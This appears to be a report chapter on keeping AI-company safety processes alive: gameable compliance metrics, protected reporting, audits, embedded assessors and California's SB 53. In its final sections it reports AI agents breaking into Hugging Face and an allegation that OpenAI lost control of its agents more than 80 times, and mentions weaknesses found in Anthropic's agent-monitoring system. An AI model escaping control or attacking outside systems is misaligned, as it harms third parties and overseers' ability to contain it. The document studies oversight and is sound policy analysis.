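The teams with the security bonus already had about a third as many server issues as the others in stage 1, when nobody could earn a bonus, and the ratio changed little afterwards. In the apps, they started with fewer issues than the other teams but finished with more, although they had also written about 80% more app code. The early gaps more likely came from existing differences between the groups than from the bonus. The students knew from the start that a bonus was coming, so some may have been careful early, but a team that wanted the largest bonus had a reason to leave faults in its first version and fix them later.

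The researchers assigned whole course sections to each condition, and some instructors taught only one kind of section, so differences in teaching could look like an effect of the reward. Rass and colleagues also treat a higher average ratio of one stage's issue density to the previous stage's as a sign of improvement on the servers (4.9 against 2.7), but by their own definition a ratio above 1 means the code got worse. The difference between the groups was not significant in either case.

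The formula also has flaws. A team with 20 issues in 2,000 lines could halve its issue density and earn five points by adding 2,000 clean lines, without fixing anything. A team that wrote almost perfect code in the first stage would have little to improve. The students did not know the exact formula, and Rass and colleagues saw no obvious cheating in the projects' histories, but employees whose pay depended on such a formula would probably study it more closely.

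The experiment ended with the semester, so it didn't measure whether the students kept checking their code when the points stopped. Grades also differ from pay as a reward, and scanner results are only a rough guide to whether an attacker could get in. A company may be safer paying engineers for the hours a check takes than for a good result, because they then gain nothing by hiding a fault.

### Measuring whether people still follow a process

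To tell whether a process has lasted, a company needs the same measurements in its third year as in its first. The most useful ones come from records that staff create in the course of their work, such as the release log, rather than from a form that asks whether they complied. Each still has a weakness:

| Measure | What it can show | How people can improve the figure without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
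| Bypasses: releases with no test result | How often staff skip the check outright | Combine many changes in one release, or make a change through a settings file that the log doesn't count |
| Overrides | Where the check doesn't fit the work | Discourage requests, so that people bypass the check quietly |
| Waiting time: from request to decision | Whether the queue gives staff a reason to avoid the check | Return the file with a trivial question, which restarts the clock |
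| Late completion: checks that finish after the decision they should inform | Whether the result could have made a difference | Open the form early and fill it in later |
| Planted test cases: known faults that reviewers should find | Whether reviewers still pay attention | Plant only obvious faults, or warn colleagues |
| Product changes: repairs that followed a check | Whether the findings have any effect | Leave an easy fault for the reviewer to find |

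A company can make its measures harder to game by reading them together. A manager can reduce overrides by discouraging them, but bypasses may rise. A reviewer who approves everything within an hour keeps waiting times short but will probably miss most of the planted faults. The company should also keep its definitions fixed, or recalculate the old figures when it changes them. Otherwise, a new definition of "release" could make behaviour seem to improve when it hasn't.

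Suppose the company in the launch example shortens its red-team test to two days in January and applies it to all its products. It releases 20 updates in the first quarter and 20 in the last:

| | January to March | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Releases with a test result on file | 20 | 20 |
| Tests that finished after the launch | 0 | 6 |
| Overrides | 1 | 5 |
| Planted leaks that testers found | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
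| Releases that engineers changed because of the test | 7 | 2 |

The late tests and the overrides suggest that the check is coming under pressure again, perhaps because the director has used the time saved to promise earlier dates. The first row doesn't show this, because it records perfect compliance all year. Five of the six late tests might be for the launches that had overrides, so the company should check whether it is counting the same launches twice.

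The fall in product changes is harder to interpret because engineers may have learned to prevent leaks, leaving testers less to find. The planted leaks help here because their number doesn't depend on the engineers' skill. But ten in each quarter are too few for a firm conclusion, as a difference of this size would occur by chance about one time in seven. To detect a fall from 80% to 60% reliably, the company would need about 80 planted leaks in each period. A small company could instead examine the leaks its testers missed and ask the testers what they were doing at the time.

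Someone has to remove planted faults before customers get the product. Testers should know that the company plants faults, but not where or when. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, testers will put their effort into spotting the planted faults, and the results will be a less accurate measure of their ordinary work.

### Punishment and protected reporting

A log might show that a test took place but not that the engineer tested the wrong version, and often only the engineer knows about the mistake. Deterrence theory implies that likely punishment should make such lapses rarer, but punishment can also make people less willing to admit to them.

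Suppose an engineer has skipped a repeat test and the company has a 10% chance of finding out. If the penalty is the same whether or not the engineer confesses, confessing raises the chance of punishment from 10% to 100%. An engineer who thought only about the penalty would confess only if the company punished concealed breaches more than ten times as severely as confessed ones. If the company waives the penalty for prompt confessions, any penalty for concealment is enough. Punishment and protected reporting can therefore work together, since a waiver gives engineers a reason to confess only if there is a penalty to avoid.

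American aviation has combined them for about 50 years. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a reporting programme. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the authority that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports.

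NASA removes details from the reports that could identify the people involved and publishes lessons for the whole industry. If someone reports a violation within ten days, the FAA waives the fine or suspension, though it can still put the violation on record. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or people with another violation in the previous five years.

Under rules like aviation's, an engineer who accidentally tested the wrong version would be protected, but one who knowingly skipped the repeat test to meet a deadline would not. An AI company would have to decide whether to protect deliberate shortcuts too. It would learn more about its deadlines if it did, but some people might treat reporting a shortcut as permission to take it.

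The aviation system has received more than two million reports, good evidence that people will use it. It is much harder to say how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved in that time, and nobody ran the system in only some regions for comparison. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how common a problem is. It may rise because people are making more mistakes or because they trust the system more.

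Anthropic's system for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is closer to a whistleblowing channel. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and in the 2024 version the company also promised to protect them from retaliation, investigate their reports and keep the board informed of trends. But the reports stay inside the company, and promising not to retaliate doesn't mean waiving the penalty for people who report their own mistakes. Anonymity may also offer little protection if only three people could have known about a breach. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it receives or what it changes as a result, so outsiders can't judge whether the channel works. Publishing annual counts of reports, confirmed breaches and fixes would help them do so without naming anyone.

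California's AI safety law, SB 53, also protects whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law's special protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary product engineer or outside contractor who notices a skipped test may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law may still help them.

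### Checks from outside the company

People inside a company can get used to its habits, and they usually depend on its leaders for their jobs. Companies in other dangerous industries therefore often have internal auditors, who take no part in the work they examine and who report to the board on whether staff follow procedures. AI companies have promised very little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven scored zero for internal audit.

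Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have improved considerably by copying each other. The largest gap was in governance, where the combined framework would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to check later whether they kept their word.

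The scores measure what companies wrote, not what their staff did. A company might have good auditors and not mention them, or describe an audit that never takes place. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks at SaferAI, whose researchers had helped develop the underlying standard, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Several companies have also rewritten their frameworks since then. The lack of internal audit is still a serious gap, because without it a company may not notice when staff stop following the rest of its framework.

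An outside reviewer could fill part of this gap. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework. The paper distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep people safe if everyone followed it. A company with a weak framework can therefore still pass a compliance review.

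Their proposal ranges from a modest review to a thorough one:

| | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, with experts in the relevant fields |
| Evidence | Documents about how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, plus internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems |
| Public disclosure | That the review took place | A summary report |
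| Effect of a breach | No delay to the company's work | Delay to certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months |

A minimal review would cost little, but it might confirm only that the company has a policy and an organisation chart. A reviewer who could test the company's systems might have discovered that Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors, while one who read only those documents would not have.

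Homewood and colleagues think reviews would probably improve compliance. They cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but offer no data from AI companies. The same research suggests a problem with reviews on fixed dates, since staff who improve because an auditor is coming in March may relax in April. Reviews also take staff time and risk leaking sensitive information, and employees may censor themselves in interviews. Yet some employees in other fields have told outside reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management. Whether employees speak openly probably depends on whether they think their manager will find out who spoke.

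Embedded assessors have more opportunity to see ordinary work because they usually work in a company's offices and have access similar to an employee's to its internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early examples. In March 2026, one employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face.

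The second visit was much more limited. The assessors could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and OpenAI has named its first group.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board. Continuous access would address fading adherence much better than a single visit, because assessors could check whether a repair still worked six months later. Over time, though, assessors may come to share the company's assumptions. Occasional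 new assessors and unannounced visits would reduce that risk. A company that can end the arrangement at any time also keeps considerable power over its assessors.

### What California's law makes enforceable

All of these reviews depend to some extent on a company's consent. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance. A breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

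The law requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and ensures that staff follow the rules. It mostly lets the company decide how strict those rules are. The company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives a reason.

This gives companies an incentive to promise less. Suppose one company writes that a red team will test every new model for at least ten days, and another writes that it will test models "as appropriate". If the first stops after nine days, it has broken its framework and may owe a fine. If the second stops after two, the attorney general would have to prove that two days were inappropriate. The second company tests its models less thoroughly but is in a better legal position. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on an ambiguous clause, and Stelling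 and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Customers, investors and possible recruits may prefer a company with specific commitments, which works against this incentive. The fine is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. A fine of that size wouldn't make most companies rewrite a rule they value, but it also wouldn't make them follow one that would delay an important model. Bad publicity or a court order may worry them more. Repeating the December 2025 scoring would show whether frameworks have become vaguer under the law, though companies also change them for other reasons.

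California can influence how much detail companies provide in their frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, lists this among the choices the state still has to make. It describes the state's law as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. Illinois has gone further in one respect. Its SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year, according to Charnock and colleagues.

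California has apparently not yet fined anyone under SB 53. The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known incident since the law took effect, exposed a gap in it. The state said the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho's outlet that Governor Gavin Newsom had been wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024.

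Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, but not SB 53. The unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

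Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that it could not contain them. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, AI companies will learn that older laws can hold them to their safety promises. Some may then follow their policies more carefully, and others may say less about them in public.
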